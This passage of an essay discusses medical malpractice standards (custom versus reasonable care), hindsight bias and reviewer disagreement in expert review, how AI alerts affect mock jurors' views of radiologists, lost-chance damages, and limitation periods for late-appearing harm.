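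Many states had moved away from custom before the institute did. By Peters's count, twelve jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom by 2000 and nine more had endorsed a reasonable-physician standard, together about 40% of the states. Another adviser to the project collected jury instructions from all fifty states in 2023 and found that most now use a "reasonably prudent physician" standard or something similar. Even where the official test is custom, judges often let experts testify that care was "acceptable" or "appropriate" without asking what other doctors do.

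Peters admits that an exact count is nearly impossible because many states' decisions conflict. Some courts still hold firmly to custom. The Nebraska Supreme Court restated the traditional test in 2018. In 2017, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a decision that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective" to set the standard.

Section 5 will change the law only as states adopt it. In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) expect states to do so at different times and to different degrees, and they warn doctors that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. Hall, who helped draft the Restatement, points out in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* that it covers only law made by judges, whereas many states have written the essentials of medical liability into statutes. Judges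 in those states, such as Oregon, must apply the statute even if they prefer section 5.

*Supreme Court Cites Torts 3d* (Hunter, 2026) reports that the US Supreme Court has already cited the new Restatement. But it did so in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026, a free speech case about a Colorado law on therapy for minors. The Court neither adopted nor rejected section 5 as the test for malpractice, which is a matter for the states.

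Its effect on patients is hard to predict. Frakes found that doctors respond when a state's courts replace one custom with another. But doctors in those states could learn the new custom from what doctors elsewhere did, whereas "regarded as competent" is a vaguer standard. In states where juries already hear about the reasonably prudent physician, section 5 may change little.

### When there is no custom

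The custom rule works only if a custom exists and someone can say what it is. Often nobody can, even in routine medicine. Patients differ in ways that make treatment hard to standardize, and Peters notes that expert witnesses usually don't know what proportion of doctors would have done what the defendant did. One physician-lawyer has suggested that finding out would take a national survey. An expert who testifies about custom may instead be describing what she would have done herself.

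The problem with judging by custom is unavoidable when a procedure is new. Suppose a surgeon is the first to try a certain operation and the patient dies. If the court looks for a custom specific to that operation, it will find none, so even a reckless performance would meet the standard. If the court compares her with surgeons who treat the same disease in the usual way, she breached the standard as soon as she began, however careful she was.

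Courts have tended towards the second answer. In the English case of *Slater v Baker and Stapleton* (1767), two medical men rebroke a patient's healing leg and fitted an experimental device to straighten it. The court held them liable because they had acted against the usual practice of surgeons.

Critics say that judging doctors by custom discourages innovation. Suppose the usual treatment for a disease seriously injures 4% of patients and a new one injures 2%. A doctor who gives the usual treatment has followed custom and isn't liable for the injuries it causes, but one who gives the new treatment has departed from custom and may be liable for every injury it causes. If each injury costs $500,000 and 3% of her injured patients win that sum, she expects to pay $300 per patient. The new treatment saves her patients $10,000 each on average, but little of that gain comes to her, so she may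 well choose the usual one.

One reply is that nobody knows the 2% in advance. Many new treatments turn out to be worse than the old ones, and a doctor who risks liability has a reason to wait for evidence. She also has safer ways to innovate, since courts have generally protected well-supervised clinical trials, and the respectable-minority rule protects doctors who use a treatment once enough respected colleagues have taken it up.

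This is less convincing because custom is not a good guide to evidence. Peters reports that one in five prescriptions is for a use that regulators have not approved, and that most of those uses have no research behind them. Doctors commonly prescribed the diet-drug combination fen-phen in this way, and some patients suffered severe injuries. Custom can also prevent people from gathering the evidence that would overturn it. Oncologists were once so sure of radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and the chest muscle under it, that they held up clinical trials of the alternatives for decades.

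There is less evidence that liability holds doctors back. Medicine is slow to change. Fifteen years after a major study showed the benefits of strict glucose control, only one in four diabetic patients was receiving the recommended number of tests each year. Habit and cost are more likely explanations than liability, since a doctor would hardly have been sued for ordering those tests. University physicians have told Peters that it was safer to "stay in the pack" with discredited methods, which is plausible but anecdotal. Frakes's findings give the argument some indirect support, because if the law draws doctors towards the national norm, it probably draws back some of those who are ahead of it.

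A court that applies a standard of reasonable or competent care has a better way to judge the first surgeon to try an operation. It can ask whether she had good evidence for expecting it to work, whether she had practised it, whether the patient knew it was new, and whether she stopped when it began to go wrong. Other surgeons can help answer these questions because most of a new operation is familiar work, such as controlling bleeding and preventing infection. They could help much less if the whole method were unfamiliar, as it may be with some work by AI systems. And when there is no custom to report, a surgeon who testifies can give the court only a personal opinion of the operation, which another surgeon may not share.

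## Getting reliable verdicts from expert reviewers

Two surgeons who review the same operation may disagree even if they accept the same standard of care. They may also agree and both be wrong, for instance because they know the patient died and can't set that knowledge aside. Disagreement and bias need different remedies. Averaging the verdicts of ten reviewers helps if some are too harsh and others too lenient, but it doesn't help if all ten are too harsh.

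### Good decisions with bad results

Knowing how a case ended can distort a reviewer's judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias leads people to overestimate how predictable the outcome was, so a juror may think a surgeon should have seen her patient's death coming. Outcome bias leads people to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even if they know how likely that was. For example, a juror may accept that the risk of death was only 8% and still think less of the surgeon for taking it. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* warns that because of these biases, jurors who know the outcome will find it very difficult to judge a defendant by what was reasonable at the time.

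Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether the outcome of a decision affects how people judge it even when they are told the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man with heart disease could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Twenty students rated that decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, so the experiment probably understated outcome bias.

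The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said it should not, but they showed the bias anyway. The bias also appeared in simple gambles, where students could not suspect, as they might with a doctor, that the person deciding knew something they didn't. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

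Experts show a similar bias. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and each reviewer saw one version of each case. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. Reviewers rated the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent in 15 of the 21 pairs.

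This is closer to real peer review than the students' ratings, but it is harder to interpret. A case summary leaves things out, so a reviewer might reasonably take a permanent injury as a sign that the patient went without oxygen for longer than the summary suggests. That inference is unlikely to explain a shift of about 30 points.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. They asked 25 Stanford students to act as a city committee and decide whether to pay someone to operate a drawbridge through the winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would cost $1 million, so hiring one made sense only if the chance of a flood exceeded 10% a year. Another 51 students acted as jurors and heard almost the same evidence, but were also told that the city had decided against an operator and a flood had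 then damaged a bakery. Of the committee members, 24% would have hired the operator, while 57% of the jurors held the city liable for not doing so.

For about half the jurors, the judge added a warning that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways the winter could have gone. The warning made no detectable difference. Of the jurors who heard it, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

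The students judged alone, without the discussion a real jury would have, and nobody told them that the bakery had to prove its case. The experiment also can't show which group judged the river's flood risk correctly. The committee members may have underestimated the risk of a flood that hadn't happened yet. Even then, the city would be paying for a decision that three-quarters of the people in its position would have made.

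### When an outcome is legitimate evidence

Reviewers should sometimes consider the outcome. Baron and Hershey explain that an outcome can be evidence about a decision when the reviewer doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew.

In the earlier example, surgeons skimped on preparation in 10% of operations, and skimping doubled the risk of a serious injury. If a reviewer knows only that a patient was injured, the chance that the surgeon skimped rises from 10% to 18%, because 20 of the 110 injuries followed careless preparation. But if the file shows exactly how the surgeon prepared, the reviewer learns nothing more about her preparation from the injury, and also counting the injury against her would be outcome bias.

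Outcomes are most useful when records are poor, or when the expert has a reason to hide what she knew. They are also useful when there are many of them. One death after a bypass operation with an 8% risk of death is very weak evidence of a mistake, but if 20 of a surgeon's 100 patients die, either she is doing something wrong or 8% is the wrong figure for her patients. Even then, the earlier decisions may have been sensible if 8% was the best estimate anyone had.

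The severity of an injury should affect how much a court awards, but not whether it finds the doctor careless. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have no systematic way to decide when an outcome is evidence about the decision that led to it.

### How often reviewers disagree

In *Variation in Expert Opinion in Medical Malpractice Review*, Posner and colleagues (1996) had 30 anaesthetists judge the care in 103 malpractice claims. Two anaesthetists reviewed each claim independently, and the two reviewers agreed on 62% of the claims.

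Agreement of 62% sounds better than it is, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Chance agreement is how often the reviewers would agree if they gave the same mix of verdicts at random. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than that, and 1 means they always agreed. Posner and colleagues found a kappa of 0.37, which implies a chance agreement of about 40%. The anaesthetists' agreement was 22 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 60.

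In a lawsuit, this disagreement lets each side look for an expert who supports its case. If 30% of anaesthetists would call a doctor's care substandard, a lawyer who asks five of them has an 83% chance of finding at least one who would say so.

Reviewers agree even less about negligence than about injury. Thomas and colleagues (2002), in *The reliability of medical record review for estimating adverse event rates*, compared three independent reviews of 500 hospital records from Utah and Colorado. Agreement (kappa) was about 0.4 on whether treatment had injured the patient, but only about 0.2 on whether negligence had done so. The estimated rates of both varied substantially with how much agreement and confidence the researchers required. The Institute of Medicine's estimate of deaths from medical error also depends on these requirements, because it relied on reviews of this kind.

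Reviewers disagree partly because they have very different thresholds for blaming medical care. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) gave 30 American and Canadian physicians the same 319 reports of patients who had developed new or worse problems after leaving hospital. One physician attributed 7% of the problems to medical care and another attributed 68%. The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26. All 30 agreed that medical care was not to blame in seven cases, but they did not unanimously blame it in any case. The physicians' experience, country and history with lawsuits did not explain the differences, so a hospital probably couldn't solve the problem by choosing more senior reviewers.

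When reviewers give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, researchers often measure agreement with an intraclass correlation. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases rather than from differences between reviewers or from chance. Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, studied all 480 deaths among patients admitted to an Ottawa hospital over three months. Four physicians scored each death from 0 to 100 for how likely the patient would have been to leave hospital alive with standard care. The intraclass correlation for a single physician was 0.14, so only about a seventh of the variation reflected differences between the deaths. The figure was low partly because 80% of the scores were zero, which left little difference to detect.

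### False alarms when faults are rare

Even a fairly accurate reviewer will make mostly false accusations if what she is looking for is rare enough. Imagine that 10 of 1,000 hospital deaths were preventable. A reviewer catches 8 of these (80%) and wrongly flags about 50 of the other 990 (5%). She judges about 95% of all the deaths correctly, but only 8 of the roughly 58 she flags were preventable.

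A hospital that took her figures at face value would report that 5.8% of its deaths were preventable, when the true share was 1%. It would also have trouble telling whether its care was getting worse, because if preventable deaths doubled from 10 to 20, the number she flagged would rise only from 58 to 65. *Preventable Deaths at Acute Care Hospitals*, a University of Ottawa thesis on the same 480 deaths, also concludes that peer review can detect only large differences in the rate of preventable deaths.

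A second reviewer with the same error rates would agree with her on about 90% of the deaths, because both would clear nearly all of them. Their kappa would be only about 0.1. This is one reason kappas for rare events such as negligent injury are so low.

*Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (Hayward and Hofer, 2001) found signs of this problem in 383 physician reviews of 111 hospital deaths. The reviews suggested that about 6% of the deaths were preventable. According to Kobewka and colleagues, that figure fell sharply once Hayward and Hofer adjusted for disagreement between reviewers and excluded patients who would probably have died within three months anyway.

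A critic in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) suspected that the reviewers wanted to show that medicine was safer than people said. The suspicion is reasonable, since the Institute of Medicine's report had made the subject controversial. The critic also pointed out that the 6% figure was remarkably close to the 8% found by the Harvard study. But this similarity is weak evidence that either figure is right, because reviewers who wrongly flag 5% of deaths as preventable will report about 6% at any hospital where preventable deaths are rare.

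The Ottawa physicians were more cautious than the invented reviewer. Nobody knew for certain which deaths had been preventable, so Kobewka and colleagues used a statistical model to infer this from how the reviewers' scores clustered. It classed 8.4% of the deaths as possibly preventable. By its estimates, a single physician flagged a quarter of those deaths with a score above 50, and 0.6% of the others, so about 79% of the deaths a physician flagged were in the possibly preventable group. If only 1% of all deaths had been in that group, that share would have been about 30%.

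A model of this kind can't detect a bias that all the reviewers share. If every physician in Ottawa was too harsh because every patient had died, some of that harshness would raise the model's estimate of preventable deaths. Kobewka and colleagues accept that hindsight probably inflated their estimate. The estimate also depends on the details of the model. In the thesis, the estimated share of possibly preventable deaths is 6.2%, with a margin of error from 0 to 15.2%.

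### Hiding the outcome

Keeping the outcome from reviewers is the obvious remedy for hindsight and outcome bias. Spokane Journal of Business' *Study questions use of paid experts in malpractice cases* describes a test of this with CT scans. Researchers mixed the scans from a malpractice suit that had settled out of court with scans from other emergency patients. They paid 31 radiologists $100 each to read the scans and did not tell them about the lawsuit or what had happened to the patients. The paid experts in the suit had identified three spinal findings that the defendant had supposedly missed. None of the 31 radiologists reported the injuries in two of those findings. In a similar trauma case that had not led to a lawsuit, 30 of the 31 read the scans correctly.

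This is only one lawsuit, and the injuries may have been real but very hard to see. Even so, the fact that 31 other radiologists missed them is a good defence. The readings cost $3,100 and were more direct evidence of what competent radiologists do than one expert's opinion could be.

The outcome of an operation is harder to hide, because a patient's death is in the record and the reviewer may have to judge what the surgeon did once the bleeding started. A hospital could instead show the reviewer the file up to each important decision and have her write down what she would do before she reads on. Somebody would have to prepare the file, and the reviewer couldn't use any legitimate evidence from the outcome until she had written down her decision.

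In court, a separate jury could decide whether the doctor was careless without hearing what happened to the patient. Kamin and Rachlinski thought this might be the only way to remove the bias completely, but they saw enormous practical difficulties. Jurors would still know that something had gone wrong because the case had gone to trial.

Medical reviewers can make the same inference if every file they receive comes from a lawsuit or a death. Mixing in cases without harm prevents this. It also shows how often a reviewer finds fault with good care, which a hospital needs to know before it trusts her verdicts. The CT study used both methods at once, so it doesn't show how much the mixing contributed. Mixing also takes more of the reviewers' time, which doubles for each disputed case if half of the files are ordinary ones.

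### Written criteria

Most expert review is implicit: reviewers apply their own unstated idea of good care. In explicit review, they apply criteria written beforehand, such as whether the patient received an antibiotic within an hour of surgery. Posner and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement between their anaesthetists on implicit review, but they did not test explicit criteria on the same claims.

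Some evidence suggests that structure helps. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists used a standardized procedure to review 48 mishaps. They agreed far more than chance would predict on whether the care was appropriate and whether someone had made an error. But agreement that is very unlikely to arise by chance can still be modest. The 30 physicians in the study by Forster and colleagues disagreed widely despite standardized training and a six-point scale with defined levels.

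Written criteria also don't remove hindsight bias if applying them takes judgement. Kamin and Rachlinski told their jurors to hold the city liable if the chance of a flood exceeded 10%. Even with this precise rule, the jurors had to estimate that chance, and they did so knowing that there had been a flood.

Criteria work best for narrow questions with observable answers. Kobewka and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure things like infections and medication errors instead of trying to count preventable deaths. Narrow measures like these make review more reliable but leave out much of what experts do. Forster and colleagues think medicine is too varied for explicit criteria to cover most injuries from treatment. Writing criteria in advance for an AI system's research would be harder still.

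### Several independent reviewers

Asking more people is a simpler way to reduce disagreement. In the table below, each reviewer has the same error rates as the one who flagged 58 of the 1,000 deaths, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| Who must flag a death | Preventable deaths flagged (of 10) | Other deaths flagged (of 990) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 8.0 | 49.5 | 14% |
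| Both of two reviewers | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| At least two of three | 9.0 | 7.2 | 56% |
| All three | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

Requiring all three reviewers to agree nearly eliminates false accusations but misses half of the preventable deaths. That may suit a licensing board deciding whether to end a surgeon's career. A hospital that wants to find and fix problems would do better requiring only two of the three to agree.

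Expert review mainly requires reviewers' time. At 1.6 hours per file, the average in the closed-claims study, one reviewer would need 1,600 hours to read all 1,000 files. Having a second reviewer read every file would double that, but the hospital could send her only the 58 deaths the first reviewer flagged. This would take about 93 more hours and give the same result as having both read everything.

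When reviewers are less accurate, more of them have to agree before their verdict is reliable. Forster and colleagues estimated that their average physician caught 64% of the injuries caused by medical care and wrongly flagged 17% of the other cases. With three such physicians, all would have to agree before a hospital could be 95% sure of a verdict. But medical care was to blame in nearly half of the cases they reviewed. If it were to blame in only 1% of cases, a unanimous verdict that care was to blame would be right about 35% of the time.

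Averaging scores helps in the same way. If one reviewer has an intraclass correlation of *r*, the usual formula gives the average of *k* reviewers a reliability of *kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)*. For the four Ottawa physicians, with *r* at 0.14, this is 0.39. Kobewka and colleagues report 0.68, which looks too high. Reaching 0.8 would take about 25 physicians by the formula.

These gains depend on reviewers judging separately. Hofer and colleagues (2000) found that discussion between reviewers did not make peer review of hospital quality more reliable. Adding reviewers also does not correct an error they all share. Even reviewers who never meet can make the same mistake if they read the same flawed summary or all know that the patient died, as colleagues at a hospital conference usually do.

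### AI as a witness and as a reviewer

AI systems now read many scans alongside radiologists, and what the AI reported can affect how people judge the radiologist later. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, compared with half when an AI system had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had detected it.

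It can be reasonable to count the AI's finding against the radiologist if she saw the alert before she decided, because she could have acted on it. But how much weight the alert deserves depends on how often the AI raises false alarms, and a juror who knows that the patient was bleeding can easily forget that most alerts might be wrong. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, telling participants how often scans that it called clear turned out to be abnormal reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

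The way a radiologist uses the AI also affects jurors' verdicts. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which the AI flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly found no bleeding. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty if she read the scan only once, after the alert, compared with 53% if she had also read it before seeing the AI's result. The jurors were at least judging how she worked as well as what happened, although one could argue that missing the bleeding twice is worse. Neither experiment tested radiologists, who might give an AI's finding more or less weight than the public does.

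AI systems can also do some of the reviewing. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, a 2025 review, describes tests of language models that search cancer patients' records for harm from drugs. In one test, the models caught about 95% of the events and cleared about 94% of the hospital encounters without an event. Only about 15% of their flags were correct, which implies that around 1% of encounters involved an event, the same share as in the invented hospital. Newer models may be more accurate, but at that rate, a model that catches 95% of events must clear about 99% of the other encounters for even half of its flags to be correct.

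The review therefore recommends using the models' flags to decide which records a person should read. This could make searching ordinary records much less work. In another study it covers, a model cut the time to review about 9,000 patients' charts from nine weeks to ten minutes.

But finding an injury is easier than judging the care that led to it. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models judged whether a drug had caused the harm described in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. Even a perfect score on that task would not show that a model can tell whether the doctor who prescribed the drug was careless. Running one model three times would also not be as good as asking three independent reviewers, because the model would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

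## Proving cause when harm arrives late

Even when every reviewer agrees that a doctor was careless, a patient who sues must prove that the carelessness injured her. Courts usually apply the but-for test, under which a mistake caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. That depends on events that never happened, so courts don't demand certainty. The patient must show that proper care would more likely than not have spared her. She recovers all her damages if the probability is above 50%, and nothing otherwise.

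The test is easy to apply to a surgeon who removes the wrong kidney, but much harder to apply when the patient was already ill and the mistake worsened her odds, or when the harm takes twenty years to appear.

### A lost chance of survival

Suppose a doctor negligently misses a patient's cancer. Prompt treatment would have given her a 40% chance of survival, but by the time another doctor finds the tumour, that chance has fallen to 25%. She dies, and a court would value her death at $1 million.

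Suppose a doctor's negligence delays treatment for 100 patients. Sixty would have died even with prompt treatment, the delay kills another 15, and 25 survive. Nobody can tell which of the 75 deaths the delay caused, so the chance that it killed any one of those patients is 15 in 75, or 20%. That is far below 50%, so none of the 75 families gets anything, even though the doctor's negligence killed 15 people.

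A family relying on statistics alone can pass the test only if the mistake more than doubled the patient's risk of death. If her risk was already 50% or higher, no mistake could more than double it. Simons (2023), in *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, calls the result a "pocket of legal immunity" for doctors whose patients are already very ill.

Most American courts that have considered the problem now award part of the damages. They usually multiply the full amount by the drop in the chance of survival. Here the drop is 15 percentage points, so the family would receive $150,000.

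Simons thinks the family should receive $200,000, because the patient has died and there is a 20% chance that the delay killed her. The totals support him, since paying $200,000 to each of the 75 families comes to $15 million, which equals the loss from the 15 extra deaths. The usual method pays each family $150,000, or $11.25 million in total, and would reach $15 million only if the 25 survivors collected too.

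Courts in two countries have ruled on nearly these facts. Mid-Atlantic Health Law Topics describes a 1983 case in Washington State in which a delayed diagnosis of lung cancer had cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. The court allowed the claim. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English doctor had mistaken a cancerous lump for a harmless one, which cut the patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected the patient's claim by three votes to two.

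### The argument over proportional damages

In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court set out the case for compensating a lost chance. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama had a history of stomach trouble when he first saw his doctor in 1995. The doctor diagnosed reflux and later gastritis, but until 1999 did not order the tests that would have revealed a tumour. Matsuyama died of stomach cancer that year. A jury found that he had a 37.5% chance of survival when the negligence began. It valued his death at $875,000 and awarded his family 37.5% of that for the lost chance.

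The court upheld the claim. It reasoned that an estimate of 49% is no more speculative than one of 51% if the evidence for each is equally good. It also thought that if a doctor's negligence made it impossible to know what would have happened otherwise, the family should not lose for that reason.

The doctor's lawyers objected that this lowered the standard of proof. The court replied that the injury was the lost chance. A plaintiff must still prove that the doctor more likely than not reduced the patient's chance of survival, but needn't prove that he caused her death. By this reasoning, a patient who recovers completely after a negligent delay was also injured, because her chance was lower for a time, yet few courts would let her sue. According to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico Leukemia Patient Fails to Revive Loss-of-Chance Claim* (2025), an appeals court in New Mexico required proof of actual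 physical harm. Simons would avoid this problem by having courts say openly that they are relaxing the proof of causation.

Another objection is that money goes to families who would have lost the patient anyway, including 60 of the 75 in the example. A dissenting judge in the Washington case *Mohr v. Grantham* (2011) also complained that only doctors face these claims, since the court had refused to apply the rule to any other profession.

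Paying the wrong families is a failure of compensation, but it matters less for deterrence, which depends on the doctor's total bill. The ordinary rule makes that total too low in some cases and too high in others. If a mistake cuts survival from 80% to 40%, it causes 40 of every 60 deaths, yet all 60 families can recover in full. At $1 million per death, the doctor pays $60 million for $40 million of harm. In *Probabilistic Tort Law*, Pressman proposes proportional damages for these cases too, and throughout the law of accidental injury, which would reduce many awards now paid in full.

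Some states allow larger awards than either formula would. In the American Law Institute podcast *Medical Malpractice in the Restatement Third of Torts*, the trial lawyer Shanin Specter explains that New Jersey reduces the award to reflect the risk the patient already faced and Pennsylvania doesn't. If all 75 families recovered in full, the doctor would pay for five times the harm caused.

Proportional damages also require reliable estimates of the odds. In Matsuyama's case, his family's expert put the chance of survival at the relevant stage of the disease between 30% and 50%, and the defence's expert put it between 25% and 40%. These ranges are wide, but doctors already use such figures to choose treatments. Most expert work has no comparable figures. For example, nobody has followed thousands of similar contract negotiations to see how often a better lawyer would have won a better clause.

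In 2024, the American Law Institute's members approved a Restatement on medical malpractice that includes a section on lost chance. Under the 2023 draft that Simons quotes, a patient has suffered harm if a provider's breach significantly increases her chance of serious injury or death. The draft took no position on whether she could sue before knowing the outcome. A companion draft on remedies recommended the usual method of calculating damages, which gives $150,000 in the example.

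States remain divided on whether patients can sue for a lost chance of a better outcome. In *Smith v. Providence Health & Services* (2017), the Oregon Supreme Court allowed a claim by a stroke patient who had missed a treatment that greatly helps a third of those who receive it. *North Carolina Supreme Court Rejects Loss of Chance Doctrine* (2021) reports that the state's highest court rejected the same kind of claim from another stroke patient.

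### The case within a case

Clients who sue their lawyers face the same problem. Suppose a lawyer misses the deadline for filing a client's claim. To recover from him, she must prove that she would have won, so the court has to hold the trial that never took place. Lawyers call this the "case within a case", as gbw.law's *Establishing Causation* explains. The client presents the evidence from her original dispute, and her former lawyer now has an incentive to argue against the claim he was hired to bring. The court tries to work out what the result should have been, according to Plaintiff Magazine, so the habits of the judge who would have heard the case shouldn't matter.

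When a client sues a lawyer for mishandling a claim, conditions for reconstructing events are about as good as they get. A court would have decided the original claim, and a court can decide it now from much the same evidence. In a medical case, nobody can rerun the growth of a tumour to see whether earlier treatment would have changed the outcome.

Cause is harder to prove when it depends on what someone else would have decided. Michael Viner and Deborah Raffin Viner, who had founded an audiobook company, blamed their lawyer for the terms of a deal, and a jury awarded them millions. The California Court of Appeal held that they did not have to prove the other side would have agreed to better terms. But the California Supreme Court ruled in *Viner v. Sweet* (2003) that the but-for test applies to negotiated deals as well as lawsuits. When the case went back, the Viners lost for lack of evidence,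 according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy. The client with the bad supply contract in the opening section would struggle for the same reason, since her supplier has little to gain by testifying that it would have accepted a stricter clause.

According to Lewis Silkin's *Supreme Court decision on professional negligence and loss of chance* (2019), a client in an English court must prove to the ordinary civil standard what she herself would have done, but the court assesses the chance that other people would have acted in her favor. If a lawyer's negligence loses her a 40% chance of winning $1 million, she can recover about $400,000 in England but nothing in California.

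A former miner named Perry lost on the first requirement when he sued his solicitors. They had failed to advise him about a payment for people who needed help with everyday tasks because of vibration damage to their hands. He had settled his claim in the first year of a compensation scheme that began in 1999, and CMS notes that he did not take the matter up until 2009. The trial judge therefore had to decide what Perry had been able to do with his hands about a decade earlier. The judge found that Perry could not honestly have claimed the payment, and the UK Supreme Court ruled for the solicitors in 2019.

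England therefore compensates clients for chances they lose through their lawyers' negligence, but since *Gregg* it has refused, in the usual case, to compensate patients for chances they lose through a delayed diagnosis. Washington compensates the patients but not the clients.

### Harm a generation later

Evidence of who caused an injury can disappear over time, along with evidence of how it happened. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol (DES) to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed a rare cancer in their teens or twenties. By then, few mothers could say whose pills they had taken, and many pharmacies had thrown away their records. About 200 companies had made the drug, so a daughter usually couldn't show that any particular company had more likely than not made the pills her mother took.

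In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court adopted market-share liability. If a daughter sued companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each company had to pay her damages in proportion to its share of sales, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills her mother took.

Suppose a company made 20% of the DES and 1,000 daughters each suffered $1 million of harm. The company probably supplied about 200 of their mothers, so it caused about $200 million of harm. Under market-share liability it pays each daughter $200,000, for a total of $200 million. It pays roughly the right amount overall even though it pays the wrong amount in every case, as a doctor does under the better version of the lost-chance rule.

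New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It based liability on shares of the national market and made a company pay even if it could prove it had not made the pills in question. By then, many courts had become wary of extending liability. Abraham (2009) attributes this to more conservative judges, academic criticism, the liability insurance crisis of 1985–86, and new laws restricting lawsuits.

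Market-share liability works for DES because the pills all carried about the same risk, so a company's share of sales was a good measure of its share of the harm. The risk of an expert judgement depends on who makes it. Suppose two radiologists each read half of a clinic's scans, and the clinic has lost the records of who read which. One misses 2% of tumours and the other misses 8%. Splitting liability by the number of scans read would make the careful radiologist pay for half the harm when she caused a fifth of it. It would also weaken her incentive to improve, because preventing a further $1 million of harm would cut her own bill by only $500,000.

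### When the time to sue runs out

Many injured people lose the right to sue because they discover the harm too late. A limitation period sets a deadline for suing. Under a discovery rule, that period starts only when the injured person learns of the harm or reasonably should have. A statute of repose ends liability a fixed time after the work, even if nobody could have discovered the harm by then. New York once had no discovery rule for injuries from drugs, so many women whose mothers had taken the drug DES while pregnant lost their claims before their cancers appeared. In 1986 the legislature reopened those claims for one year.

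The table gives the main periods for doctors, and for architects and engineers, in California and Massachusetts. Both states have separate rules for children injured by medical care.

| | California | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | One year after discovery or three years after the injury, whichever comes first | Three years after discovery, but no more than seven years after the treatment |
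| Architects and engineers | Four years after completion for obvious defects; ten for hidden defects that damage property | Three years after discovery, but no more than six years after completion or first use |

These differences matter most for harm that appears late. Massachusetts counts its seven years from the doctor's mistake, so if a radiologist misses a tumour that causes no symptoms for eight years, the patient's time to sue runs out before she knows she has a claim. California counts its three years from the injury, which its courts have generally taken to mean when the damage shows itself, so the same patient may still have time to sue there. Both states make an exception for objects that surgeons leave in the body, and California also makes one for fraud and deliberate concealment.

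Even a short delay can defeat a claim when the deadline to sue is counted from the treatment. In *Cothran v. Jauregui* (2025), as summarized by the University of Richmond, a Virginia woman sued her doctor over a lump in her breast. She argued that she had more time to sue because her treatment had continued. The state's Supreme Court held that the treatment had been substantially interrupted after an appointment in October 2018, and that her claim was too late.

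Time limits also force some patients to sue before they know how badly they have been hurt. Simons describes a Louisiana woman whose doctor's delay raised her risk of dying of cancer from 25% to 58%. She was alive at the trial, and the court upheld an award that included 33% of the damages for her possible death. If she had died before the trial, her family could have recovered full damages, because the delay had more than doubled her risk.

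There are good reasons to end liability at some point. Records disappear, and witnesses die or forget. Experts who practised at the time retire, leaving younger ones to testify about what was competent before they trained, and these younger experts may find the old standard hard to believe. Doctors now routinely give a muscle relaxant with electroconvulsive therapy, but when John Bolam was injured in 1954, many thought the drug too dangerous. A fixed end date also lets a retired doctor stop paying for insurance and lets her insurer close its accounts on her policies.

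Fixed deadlines for suing can shut out people whose injuries are slow to appear. Wayne Oliver worked around asbestos during the construction of two nuclear power plants in the 1970s, and learned in 2015 that he had mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes decades after exposure. In *Stearns v. Metropolitan Life Insurance* (2019), the Massachusetts court held that the six-year limit for construction work applied even to diseases like his, though almost nobody with mesothelioma could meet it. A legislature can allow more time for slow injuries. The European Union's new rules for defective products, including software, extend the usual ten years to 25 for such injuries.

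### What a late penalty is worth

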